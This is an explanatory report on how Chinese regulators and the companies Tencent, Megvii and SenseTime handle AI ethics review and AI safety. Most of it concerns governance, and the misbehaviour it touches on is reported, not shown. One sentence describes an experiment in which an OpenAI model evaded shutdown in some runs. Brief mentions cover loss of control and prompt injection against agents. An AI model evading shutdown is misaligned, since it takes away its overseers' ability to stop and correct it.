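# AI ethics committees and safety commitments of Chinese technology companies

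## What Chinese companies and regulators mean by AI ethics and AI safety

Chinese technology companies began publishing principles for artificial intelligence (AI) in 2018. Several have since set up ethics committees, which review internal AI projects for harm to people, unfair treatment and threats to public order. Since 2024, some companies have also signed voluntary pledges about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These pledges address larger-scale risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, or its operators losing control of it. Work on these risks is usually called frontier safety.

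A company can handle AI ethics and AI safety through one compliance function, meaning the people, documents and procedures by which it shows that it meets rules and pledges, or through two separate ones. Outsiders find it hard to tell which, partly because Chinese terms group these concepts differently from English ones. The two most important terms are *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety and security, and science and technology ethics (科技伦理), an official category of review.

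### Anquan

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety (preventing accidental harm) and security (preventing attacks and misuse), so translators have to choose how to render it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated China's national standard for generative AI services as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The translator mostly used "safety" because, in their view, the standard mainly deals with accidents and unforeseen problems, although the Chinese drafters had used "security" in their own English title. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, keeps both words, as in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. A department with *anquan* in its name may therefore defend servers, screen a chatbot's answers, test models for dangerous abilities, or do all three.

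The national standard gives the narrower official interpretation. Its appendix lists 31 risks in training data and model outputs. Eight fall under "core socialist values", starting with incitement to subvert state power and including terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and harmful false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest are commercial violations such as copyright infringement; harm to other people's health, reputation or privacy; and answers too inaccurate or unhelpful for sensitive uses such as medicine. No entry names weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of human control, though the catch-all for other illegal content could cover some requests for instructions on making weapons.

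The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 gives AI safety a far broader meaning. The standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre released it in September 2025. Both are under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) count nearly thirty risks in the framework. These include job losses, AI escaping human control, and terrorists using an AI system to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The framework proposes keeping sensitive weapons data out of training and building in "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. It is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer expect parts of it to become technical standards quickly, as happened with the first version, from 2024.

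The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank, uses *anquan* just as broadly. A single chapter of its report on the governance of AI *anquan*, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), covers both a lawsuit over age discrimination by an AI hiring tool and an experiment in which an OpenAI model evaded shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. A Western company would probably send the first case to its lawyers or responsible-AI team and the second to its safety researchers.

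### Science and technology ethics

The official ethics category reaches well beyond AI. The government set out its approach to science and technology ethics in 2022, issued general review measures in 2023, and over those years raised AI to a priority field alongside the life sciences, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. That newsletter also carries an unofficial translation of the AI-specific measures of 2026, which oblige companies engaged in AI research and development to set up ethics committees. The measures apply to AI work that may raise ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Reviewers look at six things:

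- whether the work benefits people, and whether its risks are in proportion to its benefits
- fairness, including bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation"
- controllability and trustworthiness
- transparency and explainability
- accountability, with logs that allow an outsider to trace what happened
- privacy

AI ethics in China concerns social order and collective interests, so readers who equate ethics with individual rights will misjudge it. CSET's introduction to its translation of the draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* describes a review meant to confirm that a technology neither endangers human life nor undermines the social order led by the Communist Party. *Lofty Principles, Conflicting Interests* (Arcesati 2021) made a similar point about earlier texts, arguing that Chinese officials frame ethical questions around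 the interests of the collective, for which the party-state claims to speak. Ethics reviewers and content censors therefore share a concern with public order.

Each category also appears as part of the other. In 2019 an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology issued eight governance principles for AI, the most official Chinese statement on AI ethics at the time. One of the eight is *anquan kekong*, "safe and controllable", which makes *anquan* a part of ethics. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body that CAICT leads, instead includes ethics in its safety benchmark, which CAICT describes as testing models for content safety, data safety, and science and technology ethics.

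Some risks fall mainly under one of the two terms. Framework 2.0 lists weapons knowledge as an *anquan* risk, and none of the six ethics criteria mentions it. Algorithmic exploitation is an ethics risk. Geopolitechs gives the example of ride-hailing and food-delivery platforms whose software exploits workers, and the 31-item list has no separate entry for this.

Emotional dependence on a chatbot is both an ethics and a safety issue. When the industry ministry began a trial of ethics review in May 2026, Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) named emotional dependence and algorithmic discrimination as increasingly prominent ethical risks. Framework 2.0 also lists emotional dependence, and China Daily (2025) quotes the drafters' view that it "creates social and ethical risks". Under rules in force since July 2026, a company that sells AI companions must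 submit an *anquan* assessment to the provincial internet regulator when it launches the service, and again if the service reaches a million registered users. If the product strongly affects users' emotions, the ethics committee may have to consider it too.

Framework 2.0 treats loss of control as an extreme risk that calls for emergency shutdown. The ethics criterion of controllability is more modest. It covers whether users can steer and interrupt a system's basic operation, and whether the developer has monitoring and emergency plans. It does not require testing whether a model deceives its evaluators or resists shutdown. Chinese ethicists do address the larger problem, however. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (杨, 陈 and colleagues, 2026), published by an institute for science and technology ethics at Fudan University in Shanghai, discusses risk in an age of superintelligence.

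### Who supervises what

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), a central government agency, regulates online content, recommendation algorithms and generative AI services for the public. Its officials also guide TC260, a committee whose standards set the requirements a service must meet.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the AI industry and wants it to grow. CAICT does research for the ministry and leads much of the work of the AIIA, which has gathered company pledges on AI safety since 2024. MIIT is now also in charge of AI ethics governance under the 2026 measures, which it issued with nine other departments. The Ministry of Science and Technology coordinates ethics supervision across all the sciences. Ethics committees register on a national platform for science and technology ethics and submit a report there every year.

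In 2019 the science ministry and MIIT were both writing about AI ethics. The science ministry backed the Beijing AI Principles and the eight governance principles, while MIIT backed an industry pledge on self-discipline that CAICT had drafted, according to an essay for the British innovation foundation Nesta. MIIT has since taken up *anquan* too. In July 2025 its AI standards committee published a plan for safety governance standards in industry. A company that deals with MIIT may therefore deal with it on both ethics and *anquan*.

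Filing (备案) is the CAC's main way of controlling chatbots. A company must file any generative AI service that it offers to the public in mainland China and that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a guide for the law firm Han Kun, explains that research and purely internal use are exempt. Some recommendation and deepfake-type algorithms need a separate filing. Before filing, the company assesses its service as the national standard describes. It builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and refreshes the bank every month. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be free of all these risks. Two further banks, of at least 500 questions each, test whether the model refuses the questions it should refuse and answers those it should answer, including ordinary questions about China's political system and history. The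 standard also bars a company from collecting training data from a source if more than 5 percent of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy". By the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), companies had completed 748 generative AI filings and registered another 435 applications or functions. Registration is a lighter procedure for products that directly call a filed model.

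The standard's minimum question counts show how far ethics is already part of an *anquan* test. The standard requires at least 50 questions for each of the nine kinds of discrimination, or 450 in total, and at least 50 for each of the eight risks under core socialist values, or 400 in total. It sets no minimum for frontier safety. The exemption for internal use also matters for frontier safety, because a powerful model can be dangerous before the public has access to it.

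The filing rules also overlap with the ethics review system. The authorities organise a second ethics review, called the expert re-examination, for a short list of AI projects. The list includes software able to influence public opinion or mobilise society, and the filing rules use nearly the same wording to define when a company must file. To avoid duplication, the 2026 measures allow a company to skip the re-examination where filing already includes ethical requirements. The company's own committee must still conduct the first review.

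Observers disagree about what this means for the companies' pledges on severe risks. Alex Colville's *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) notes that 10 of the 17 companies behind the AIIA's safety commitments of December 2024 contributed to the generative AI standard. Colville infers that "safety" in the pledge probably means what it means in the standard, which puts the regime's political security first. Sheehan and Singer agree that content control has driven the binding rules and will continue to, but they see in Framework 2.0 a real attempt to address weapons misuse and loss of control early.

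Colville's inference goes too far. A company that helps write a content standard can still use a broad word in a different sense in other documents it signs. His argument about incentives is stronger. A company that fails the content test cannot legally launch its chatbot, but a company that never tests whether its chatbot will help with pathogens breaks no rule in the standard. An *anquan* team with limited staff will therefore probably do the content work first.

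### Five questions for telling one function from two

No regulator has defined when ethics and frontier safety count as one compliance function. The five questions below are a home-made yardstick.

1. Do the same people do both jobs? Committee charters and membership lists can answer this, as can the job titles in annual reports and in prospectuses, the documents that companies publish for investors before a share listing. The 2026 measures call for committee members with backgrounds in AI technology, applications, ethics and law; a specialist in dangerous capabilities is optional. CAICT's researchers observe that in large companies AI *anquan* usually belongs to one business department, although the work also needs the IT, research and legal staff. They doubt that a small department can move a large group.

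2. Do the same documents cover both? A company might have one set of AI principles that runs from bias to loss of control. Or it might publish ethics principles and, separately, a safety framework, which states what model capabilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them and what it does if they appear.

3. Do the same tests cover both? The best evidence is in model reports, the technical papers that developers release with a new model. Results for bias and for help with cyberattacks may come from one evaluation or from two unrelated ones, and often a report has only one of the two. The name of a test is a poor guide. Ding found that the first round of CAICT's safety benchmark, in April 2024, included models' "appeal for power", while the update for early 2025 reported nothing but hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up.

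4. Does the same authority receive the results? Filing results go to the CAC, and ethics committees report through the national ethics platform. Companies that signed the AIIA's commitments disclose their practices through CAICT. A prospectus may describe a company's filings and ethics registration side by side, which would at least show who handles the paperwork.

5. Can either body stop a release? Under the 2026 measures an ethics committee may reject a project or suspend one that it had approved. A charter might give a safety team the same power, or only the right to advise. A release that a company actually delayed or dropped is stronger evidence than any charter, provided that the company gives its reasons and that commercial ones do not explain the delay equally well.

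A company might treat AI ethics and AI safety as one function at the executive level but as two functions below it. For example, the same executives might sit on both the ethics and safety bodies while separate teams run the tests.

A company that has published no charter and no weapons tests may still have an ethics committee, and it may still have run the tests. The measures require ethics committees to submit annual reports to the government, but the AI-specific text contains no duty to publish them. Companies also run internal safety tests that they do not describe in public. Arcesati found in 2021 that few Chinese companies had turned their ethical commitments into concrete procedures, so a committee's name on a website is weak evidence that any review takes place.

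## Tencent and its "tech for good" programme

Tencent runs the messaging app WeChat (called Weixin in China) and publishes some of the world's most popular online games. Its slogan "tech for good" (科技向善) covers charity, rules for the company's own products and, more recently, the review of its AI systems. Different parts of the company run these activities, although the shared slogan makes them look like a single programme.

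### From research project to company mission

The slogan began at the Tencent Research Institute, the company's in-house think tank, whose *Tech for Good* project consisted of interviews, surveys, case studies, an award and an annual forum. Pony Ma, Tencent's co-founder and chief executive, then adopted the idea, writing in the company's social responsibility report for 2018 (Tencent, 2019) that he hoped it would become part of the company's vision and mission.

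Pony Ma announced in a WeChat post in May 2019 that "tech for good" would be part of Tencent's new mission and vision, according to Pandaily's *Tencent's Pony Ma Declares Company's New Mission And Vision Statement*. *Tencent Marks Anniversary by Touting Its Tech as Good for Society* (Ding Yi, 2019) reports that the company made it official that November, on its 21st anniversary. By then the slogan had a commercial first half and read "Value for Users, Tech for Good".

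In practice, the early programme was mostly corporate charity. Tencent's *Driving Positive Change* (2020) describes a social responsibility department, liaison officers in every department and region, and an internal award that drew applications from nearly 200 project teams. One of the seven winners was 9.9 Giving Day, an online fundraising campaign that raised RMB 1.78 billion from the public over three days in 2019.

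In April 2021, Tencent announced RMB 50 billion (then about US$7.7 billion) for public welfare, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *Tencent announces 50 bln yuan of investment in public welfare* (2021), and set up a unit for "sustainable social value". The company's review of the unit's first five years, *可持续作答* (Tencent, 2026), puts total project spending at RMB 15.7 billion. If all of that counts towards the 2021 pledge, Tencent has spent a little under a third of it. By comparison, the company spent RMB 70.7 billion on research and development in 2024 alone, according to Huanqiu, a state-run news site.

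### The ARCC principles

Ma proposed four principles for AI in late 2018. Jason Si, who heads the Tencent Research Institute, translated them as "available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable". He pronounced the acronym, ARCC, as "ark" and compared the principles to Noah's Ark. In 2021, Arcesati judged them the most detailed that any Chinese company had issued.

The table sorts the demands in the text that the Tencent Research Institute published. Tencent does not separate ethics from safety in this way, and some demands could go in either column.

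| Principle | Mainly ethical demands | Mainly safety demands |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Give as many people as possible access to AI; respect dignity, rights and cultural diversity; use accurate and representative data, and find and remove bias | None |
| Reliable | Protect privacy from the design stage; prevent abuse of data | Withstand cyberattacks and unintended consequences; test systems rigorously; protect digital, physical and political security |
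| Comprehensible | Explain decisions where appropriate; tell users about a system's purpose and limits; let people challenge decisions and obtain redress | Audit algorithms |
| Controllable | Avoid harming the interests of individuals | Keep humans in effective control; set limits on where AI may be used; make sure that any future artificial general intelligence or superintelligence serves humanity |

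ARCC covered both bias and superintelligence in 2018, years before Chinese companies signed pledges on frontier safety. In its stated principles, Tencent treated ethics and safety as one subject.

The principles are much less definite about what a developer must do. The World Economic Forum's *These rules could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI* (2019) illustrates them with Tencent products. The example for "available" is Miying, a system that screens medical images for signs of cancer and refers high-risk cases to doctors. The example for "reliable" is a self-driving car that Tencent tested for more than a thousand kilometres on a closed site before getting a licence for public roads in Shenzhen. The article gives no product for "controllable", but argues that worries about AI wiping out humanity should not hold back the technology, provided that benefits substantially outweigh risks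 and developers take precautions against foreseeable risks.

The institute asks that benefits outweigh the "controllable risks", but its text has no rule for risks that nobody knows how to control, where frontier safety matters most. It also does not specify a test that would reveal such a risk or who would have to act on it. The institute did present ethics as only a first step, to be followed by binding standards, criminal law and international law.

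Tencent also distinguished ARCC from "tech for good" at the time. In slides hosted by the LF AI Foundation, an open-source software body, the company placed ARCC under trust in technology and "tech for good" under a separate heading about a sustainable society, both within a wider scheme called "tech ethics".

### The proposals of March 2019

In March 2019, Ma and Robin Li, chief executive of the search company Baidu, submitted separate proposals on the subject at the "two sessions", the annual meetings of China's legislature and its political advisory body. Baidu already had its own AI principles.

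Ma asked the government to step up ethical regulation of emerging technologies, including big data, AI and gene editing, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's tech billionaires back ethical rules to guide development of AI*. He argued that technology ethics were essential to China's innovation strategy and its digital businesses. Li, who concentrated on AI, urged officials to consult experts, companies, users and the public when drawing up rules, and wanted China to take an active part in the international debate.

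Li's proposal met with some scepticism. A year earlier he had caused an outcry by saying that Chinese people were willing to give up privacy for convenience, according to the South China Morning Post's *China wants to make its own rules for AI ethics*.

The proposals show that two of China's largest technology companies publicly asked for ethics rules well before the state made ethics committees compulsory. They are weaker evidence that either man influenced those rules, because the science ministry was working on its own principles that year.

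### Charity

Tencent intends its social value unit, which it distinguishes from traditional philanthropy, to work where state priorities, public benefit and the company's strengths overlap. Many of the unit's projects use AI. One gives doctors in poorer areas diagnostic software and digital records for breast and cervical cancer screening. By Tencent's count, it had reached more than 700,000 women in over 40 counties and cities by the end of 2025. That figure does not show how many cancers doctors found earlier because of the software.

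Tencent's charity platform has raised RMB 37.4 billion since it began, but that money comes from donors and should not be counted as the company's own spending. The five-year review only briefly mentions help in finding missing people, a popular example of face recognition used for good, as a feature of the messaging app QQ. The company does not say how many people have been found.

None of this work involves checking whether an AI model is fair or safe. Tencent's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2025* (2026) also states that investment gains fund the social value projects, separately from the budget for developing products and technology. Tencent now uses "AI for good" mostly to mean applying AI to good causes. Its *腾讯可持续社会价值报告 2025* presents "AI for good" as the natural extension of tech for good, in chapters on daily life, industry and social problems.

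### Limits on minors' gaming

The best-documented product rule limits how children use Tencent's games. In mainland China, minors can log in only between 8 and 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Spending caps vary by age, and children under 12 cannot spend anything.

Every player registers under a real name, which Tencent's system compares with police data. The system then applies the time and spending limits to minors' accounts. Children can evade the limits by borrowing or renting an adult's account, so Tencent also uses an AI model to flag accounts that a child seems to be using. Face recognition then helps to verify the player, and the system can block the account.

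Parents can add limits through a separate tool, launched in 2017. Tencent claims that it has more than 80 million users in one document and more than 80 million families in another, so the figure is only a rough indication of its use.

As evidence that limits work, Tencent cites a games industry association's finding that 71 percent of minors played for less than three hours a week in 2025 and more than 90 percent stayed within the monthly spending limits. The permitted hours add up to three in a week without a public holiday, so the other 29 percent either used all the time allowed or played outside the rules, perhaps on someone else's account. The figures cover the whole industry and include no comparison from before the limits, so they cannot show how much difference Tencent's own system made.

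The system also involves an ethical trade-off, because it protects children by collecting more information about everyone. An adult whose playing habits resemble a teenager's may have to pass a facial recognition check. ARCC includes both protection from harm and privacy by design, but gives no guidance on how to weigh one against the other.

A cross-departmental committee led by senior managers oversees these policies and is responsible for protecting minors across games, video and social media. A different committee reviews AI models.

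### How large models changed the review of AI

Tencent unveiled its large language model, Hunyuan, in September 2023. It adopted a policy on data security in AI the same month, according to IMD, a Swiss business school. In January 2024 the Tencent Research Institute, whose policy researchers had promoted ARCC, published a report with partners on the security and ethics of large models. ChinAI Newsletter's *Tencent Research Institute releases Large Model Security & Ethics Report* (2024) lists among the co-authors the Hunyuan team, which builds the model, and Tencent's Zhuque security lab, which attacks it to find weaknesses, as well as groups at Tsinghua and Zhejiang universities.

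The report linked the two subjects mainly through value alignment, meaning methods for making a model behave in line with human values. An aligned model should refuse both to insult a minority and to help a criminal. Tencent has since helped write a local standard on value alignment for Shenzhen.

Tencent's environmental, social and governance (ESG) report for 2024 grouped this work under the heading "AI Safety Governance". The company traced its approach to the four principles of 2018 and promised to integrate "ethics and safety" into development. It also named some procedures, including a system for evaluating and approving new generative AI products and features. More than 1,000 employees took part in its internal security assessments, which covered harmful content, privacy and model security.

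#### The AI Technical Committee

The AI Technical Committee has the broadest role of Tencent's bodies and sits under a company-wide technical committee. Its members are the AI technical leads of Tencent's business groups. It coordinates work across departments, assesses the security of AI projects and guides their governance. Its working groups cover AI evaluation, trustworthy AI and recommendation algorithms, and they also consider ethical issues.

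One committee is therefore formally responsible for both ethics and security. But its members are engineers, whereas the 2026 state measures call for ethics committees to include people with backgrounds in ethics and law as well. Tencent may have a separate committee for that purpose, or may add other members when a case requires them. Lawyers do take part in the company's pre-launch reviews, together with technical, security and operations staff. These reviews check that a model is safe and complies with regulations. After launch, automated monitoring and manual sampling track its accuracy, stability and fairness.

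The extent of the committee's power is less clear. Tencent describes a parallel committee for cybersecurity that meets every month and can take critical matters to senior executives. Its description of the AI committee mentions neither this ability nor an explicit right to stop a release. New AI products go through an approval system, so somebody can presumably refuse approval, but it is unclear who.

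The board also has no committee devoted to AI or ethics. Tencent's annual report, *2025 年報* (2026), lists five committees: audit, corporate governance, investment, nomination and remuneration. The corporate governance committee, chaired by Charles Searle, a director from Tencent's long-term shareholder Naspers, oversees environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. The committee meets twice a year and follows these matters through a management working group, which has special committees for privacy, biodiversity, diversity, communication and suppliers. The group has no special committee for AI, although the annual ESG report now has a standard chapter on it.

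#### New principles, and what they left out

In its report on 2025 Tencent introduced five "Responsible AI Principles", whose full text is on Tencent's website. They commit the company to:

- AI that always serves humanity
- managing risks to privacy, data security and fairness, and preventing misuse
- identifying and responding to risks during development, deployment and operation, with "safety red lines"
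- telling users what AI can and cannot do
- working with others in the industry on standards and responsible use

These principles focus more on management and less on the distant future than ARCC does. They have no equivalent of ARCC's demands for effective human control and for precautions against superintelligence. The red lines come closest to frontier safety, because a red line could be a dangerous capability that a model must not have. But the principles do not specify any red lines, so an outsider cannot tell whether they concern bioweapons, political content or leaked personal data.

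The company's research topics similarly include value alignment, privacy, deepfake detection, risk control for AI-generated content and the security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Work on agents could be relevant to loss of control, but the specific threats Tencent describes are familiar security problems, such as hidden instructions that hijack a model, leaked data and stolen computing power. They do not include help with weapons. Tencent has also signed the AIIA's safety commitments, which it presents as a pledge to build safety into research and application.

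Tencent has released the weights of text, image, video and 3D models for others to download, which makes review before release more important. The company can monitor a chatbot on its own servers and correct it after complaints, but it cannot do this for a copy running on someone else's computer.

### Reputation, regulation and the company's reply

Arcesati argued in 2021 that Chinese companies' AI principles might be empty commitments that serve only to improve their reputation. She acknowledged that the companies meant well but noted that they were reluctant to adopt costly safeguards. They also had a reason to act before regulators or the public turned against them.

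Tencent's own documents partly support this. Its ESG working group has a communication committee whose tasks include strengthening recognition among outsiders, and the company lists its ratings and awards at length. It also explicitly lists state concern as a criterion for choosing social projects. The programme's strictest product rule, on minors' gaming hours, enforces government policy.

Ma anticipated the criticism that the programme was only for show. In the report on 2019 he wrote that tech for good was "neither empty talk nor an unrealistic fantasy" and belonged in every line of code. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, added that responsibility was a lasting commitment that ran through the company's history. These statements don't prove that Tencent is sincere, but the timing of its actions is some evidence in its favour. Tencent introduced its AI principles and parental controls before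 the binding rules on generative AI, and Arcesati herself found that much of the companies' research on AI ethics predated the government's growing interest. Tencent has also included social value in the performance assessments of some key business units.

On AI, the criticism of 2021 is now only partly right. Tencent has since named a committee, an approval system and a sequence of reviews, the kind of procedures Arcesati found lacking, but a record of results is still missing. In its ESG report for 2025, the company counts more than 70 investigations of serious staff misconduct and more than 90 dismissals, but the chapter on AI gives no comparable number of products that reviewers rejected, delayed or sent back for changes.

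## Megvii and SenseTime: ethics committees at face-recognition companies

Megvii and SenseTime built their businesses on face-recognition software, and both have sold it to Chinese police forces and city governments. Critics accused them of helping the authorities to monitor Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, in north-western China. Unlike Tencent, where AI is one product among many, both companies faced an ethical dispute over their main product.

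Both companies set up ethics committees during the dispute and applied to list their shares in Hong Kong within the next two years. Critics describe such committees as "ethics washing", in which a company announces principles to improve its reputation but keeps selling the same products. Megvii and SenseTime reply that their policies are real, and SenseTime says its reviewers can stop a product.

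### The accusations and the sanctions

In May 2019, the campaign group Human Rights Watch published an analysis of an app that police in Xinjiang used to collect information about residents and single out some of them for investigation. It reported that the app contained code from Face++, Megvii's face-recognition platform. Human Rights Watch later corrected the report, saying that the code did not work in the app and that Megvii appeared not to have collaborated on it. The correction did not settle every question about Megvii's work for the police. According to Fortune (2019), the original report had meanwhile fuelled rumours that the United States might ban the company.

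In October 2019, the US Commerce Department put Megvii and seven other Chinese technology firms on its Entity List, which stops American companies from selling to them without a licence. It accused the firms of taking part in repression and high-technology surveillance in Xinjiang. For SenseTime, the department listed a Beijing subsidiary, according to The Standard's *Testing time for SenseTime IPO*. Megvii objected that it had earned only about 1 percent of its revenue in Xinjiang in 2018 and nothing there in the first half of 2019.

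In December 2020, IPVM, an American research firm that covers the surveillance industry, published an internal Huawei document about a 2018 test of Megvii's software on Huawei equipment. The document listed a "Uyghur alert" among the functions that had passed. Megvii replied that it does not design its systems to target or label ethnic groups. The test suggests the kind of function an ethics committee would have had to look for, but it is not evidence that Megvii's committee failed, because the company did not have one yet.

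In December 2021, the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in SenseTime and, a few days later, in Megvii.

### Megvii's principles and its prospectus

Megvii (2019) published six Core Principles on 8 July 2019:

- integrity, including obedience to the law and the promise that "we do not weaponize our technologies"
- human oversight of AI systems and their decisions
- technical robustness and security
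- fairness and diversity
- accountability, including auditable systems and prompt action on errors and bias
- protection of data and privacy

Under the fairness principle, developers should reduce bias and make AI available to everyone regardless of race. This protects people who use the software, but not people whom a police camera picks out in a crowd. A system could serve all its users equally well and still sort the people it films by ethnicity. The principles do not rule out this use or any type of customer.

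Seven weeks later, on 25 August, Megvii applied to list in Hong Kong. The Star's *Alibaba-backed startup tests investors’ appetite for AI security in Hong Kong* (2019) reported, citing the draft prospectus, that products for public safety and traffic management brought in 73 percent of revenue in the first half of the year. An ethics committee that seriously restricted sales to the police would therefore have threatened the business that investors were about to buy into.

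The prospectus gave ethics a section of its own, according to finews.asia's *Chinese AI Firm Assures Ethics With Standalone Section in IPO Prospectus*. By then the six principles had become eight. In a letter to investors, which the South China Morning Post quoted, a Megvii executive called them "real policies, not mere words" while admitting that these were early days. The company described three main safeguards:

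- An AI Ethics Committee with some external members reviews ethical issues and briefs the board on its decisions and recommendations.
- Employees can report concerns through a whistle-blowing procedure.
- Customers must promise not to use the technology for illegal or inappropriate purposes, including infringement of human rights. Quartz's *Chinese AI startup Megvii files for Hong Kong listing amid protests* found the same promise in the terms of use of Face++.

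The customers' promise is in theory the strongest of these, because a contract can give Megvii grounds to cut off a buyer. In practice, enforcing it against a Chinese police force would require Megvii to tell the police that their surveillance infringed human rights and give up the sale, and the state that employs the police also decides what is illegal.

The committee advised the board. Arcesati writes that it was supposed to base its recommendations on internal investigations and whistle-blowers' reports, but she could not establish that it had changed anything. She also reports that one of the international experts listed as members said he had never joined. Outside experts are included mainly to give a committee independence, and naming one who denies being a member undermines that purpose.

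Megvii did more on ethics outside the company. One of its executives sat on the expert committee that wrote the science ministry's eight governance principles in 2019. In January 2020 the company also set up an AI governance research institute, which first published a list of the ten most discussed AI governance events of the previous year. Such an institute can study ethical problems without having any say over contracts. Fu Yingbo, a Megvii executive, told a conference that AI had brought problems such as threats to privacy. Megvii presented its ethics committee as part of a "robust system" for applying its principles.

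### SenseTime's committee

SenseTime formally established its AI Ethics and Governance Committee in January 2020, three months after the US sanctions. *商汤科技AI伦理与治理前沿实践* (2022), the company's report on its ethics work, describes the committee as a response to national policy. The central government had approved plans for a national science and technology ethics committee in July 2019 and set it up that October. SenseTime had also begun collecting cases of good and bad uses of AI from around the world in 2019, as reference material for its developers. The sanctions may also have prompted the committee, since they came in the same month as the national committee and an ethics committee was a sensible response to either.

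In 2022 the committee had six members. Four were SenseTime executives with backgrounds in technology, engineering, law and ethics, and two were outside experts. The chair, Zhang Wang, is a SenseTime vice-president, and another member, Yang Fan, is a co-founder. The committee answers to the board and has a secretariat, a group of expert advisers and a working group. According to SenseTime's *AI Ethics and Governance*, the board or at least two internal members nominate the outside experts, who come from universities, think tanks or technology companies.

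Insiders therefore choose the outside members and outnumber them two to one. The scholars most visibly connected with SenseTime's ethics work also have other ties to the company. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University are listed first on the steering panel for the 2022 report. Ji runs an AI ethics research centre that SenseTime and his university founded together in 2021. Xue is now an independent non-executive director of SenseTime and chairs the board's corporate governance committee, according to the company's *Annual Report 2025*. His seat gives someone who knows AI governance a place on the board, which Tencent's ethics reviewers do not obviously have, but it also makes him less of an outsider.

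SenseTime claims much greater powers for its committee than Megvii did. In its September 2022 white paper, the company says reviewers can reject a proposed product, interrupt one in development or withdraw one already on sale. Every AI product must go through an online review platform when a team proposes it, before release and while in operation.

The reviewers assign each product to one of five levels. The white paper defines the levels, and SenseTime's handbook *商汤科技AI伦理与治理宣传手册*, which the committee published in December 2025, describes the treatment for each.

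| Level | Definition | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | No machine learning or other AI functions | Counts as free of ethical risk |
| E1 | No obvious effect on product safety, individual rights, fair markets, public safety or the environment | Review before release |
| E2 | Indirect or potentially important effect on any of these | Review before release, then checks on some products |
| E3 | Direct effect on any of these | Review before release, then checks on every product |
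| E4 | Breaks the law or goes against SenseTime's ethical principles | The team must redesign or abandon it |

A review begins when the product team opens a ticket and fills in a self-assessment. The ethics reviewers set the level and send back a list of points that the team must address during development. Before release, the team supplies evidence on each point. If the reviewers are not satisfied, the team must make changes or provide more information and apply again. After release, the reviewers may ask for documents or for help interviewing customers and users.

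SenseTime judges its products against three principles (sustainable development, putting people first and human control of technology), which it divides into 11 criteria and then 36 detailed indicators. The criteria include freedom from bias, privacy, respect for human rights, explainability and accountability. This procedure was unusually specific for AI ethics in 2022 and went well beyond the general principles that Arcesati had found at most Chinese companies a year earlier.

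#### Face recognition under SenseTime's own rules

A face-recognition system for the police would presumably be an E3 product, because it directly affects individual rights and public safety. SenseTime allows E3 products if they pass review. But "putting people first" includes protecting human rights and using technology without bias, so software that picks out people by ethnicity for the police ought to be E4, which means the team must redesign or drop it. Neither the white paper nor the handbook gives the committee's rating for any of SenseTime's surveillance products, which is what an outsider would most want to know about the committee.

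SenseTime devotes the white paper's chapter on ethical product design to a robot that plays Chinese chess with children. It praises the robot for keeping them away from screens and bringing families together. The accusations that the company had helped oppress people concerned other products.

The white paper treats discrimination as something users may be mistaken about. SenseTime complains that some people mistake temporary technical problems for lasting ethical ones, for example by calling it algorithmic discrimination when a newly installed system recognises faces badly. The complaint may be fair in some cases, but critics of the software's use in Xinjiang feared that it would recognise Uyghurs too well, a problem that greater accuracy would make worse.

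The checks after release have a similar gap. In its *Sustainability Report 2024*, SenseTime promises regular visits to customers or consumers to confirm that a product has caused no ethical problems, but the customer for a police system is the police. The report also lists the issues that concern each group of stakeholders. It assigns "technology ethics" to users, community welfare to communities and the public, and responsible marketing to the media and non-governmental organisations. It has no separate group for people who are recorded by SenseTime's cameras but are not its users.

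#### Results

SenseTime's 2022 reports, the ethics chapter of its sustainability report for 2024 and the 2025 handbook give no count of products that the committee reviewed, changed or refused. The company's self-reported figures cover other activities. For instance, it says it had helped write 34 standards related to AI ethics by the end of 2024, 13 of them international.

In 2024 an external auditor examined SenseTime's ethics rules, its review platform and some review projects. The company promised to use the results to improve its process, but did not publish them or name the auditor in its report. In January 2025 it passed a pilot certification for ethics committees that the science ministry and the market regulator had launched. The audit and certification are evidence that SenseTime has an ethics committee, as the 2026 measures now require, and that the committee follows a procedure,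 but they do not show whether it has ever refused a profitable product.

SenseTime plans to publish reports on its ethics reviews in 2026 and 2027. If the reports include the number of E4 decisions and some examples, outsiders will be able to judge the committee by its work for the first time.

### SenseTime's Hong Kong listing

In June 2021, two months before SenseTime applied to list, a United Nations department included the company's code of ethics in a guide to existing resources on AI strategy. SenseTime (2021) announced the inclusion accurately. In an August article about the planned listing, Fortune (2021) wrote that SenseTime had released the code in collaboration with the United Nations. The error was Fortune's, but it shows how an ethics document can help a company's reputation, since a reader would reasonably have concluded that the UN had helped to write SenseTime's rules.

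In a filing quoted by the South China Morning Post, SenseTime also warned investors that it might be unable to compete in some lines of business if its subsidiary stayed on the Entity List for long. The sanctions had done limited damage by then. Revenue grew by 14 percent in 2020, to nearly US$526 million, and Fortune found that the company was still expanding in Japan and Southeast Asia.

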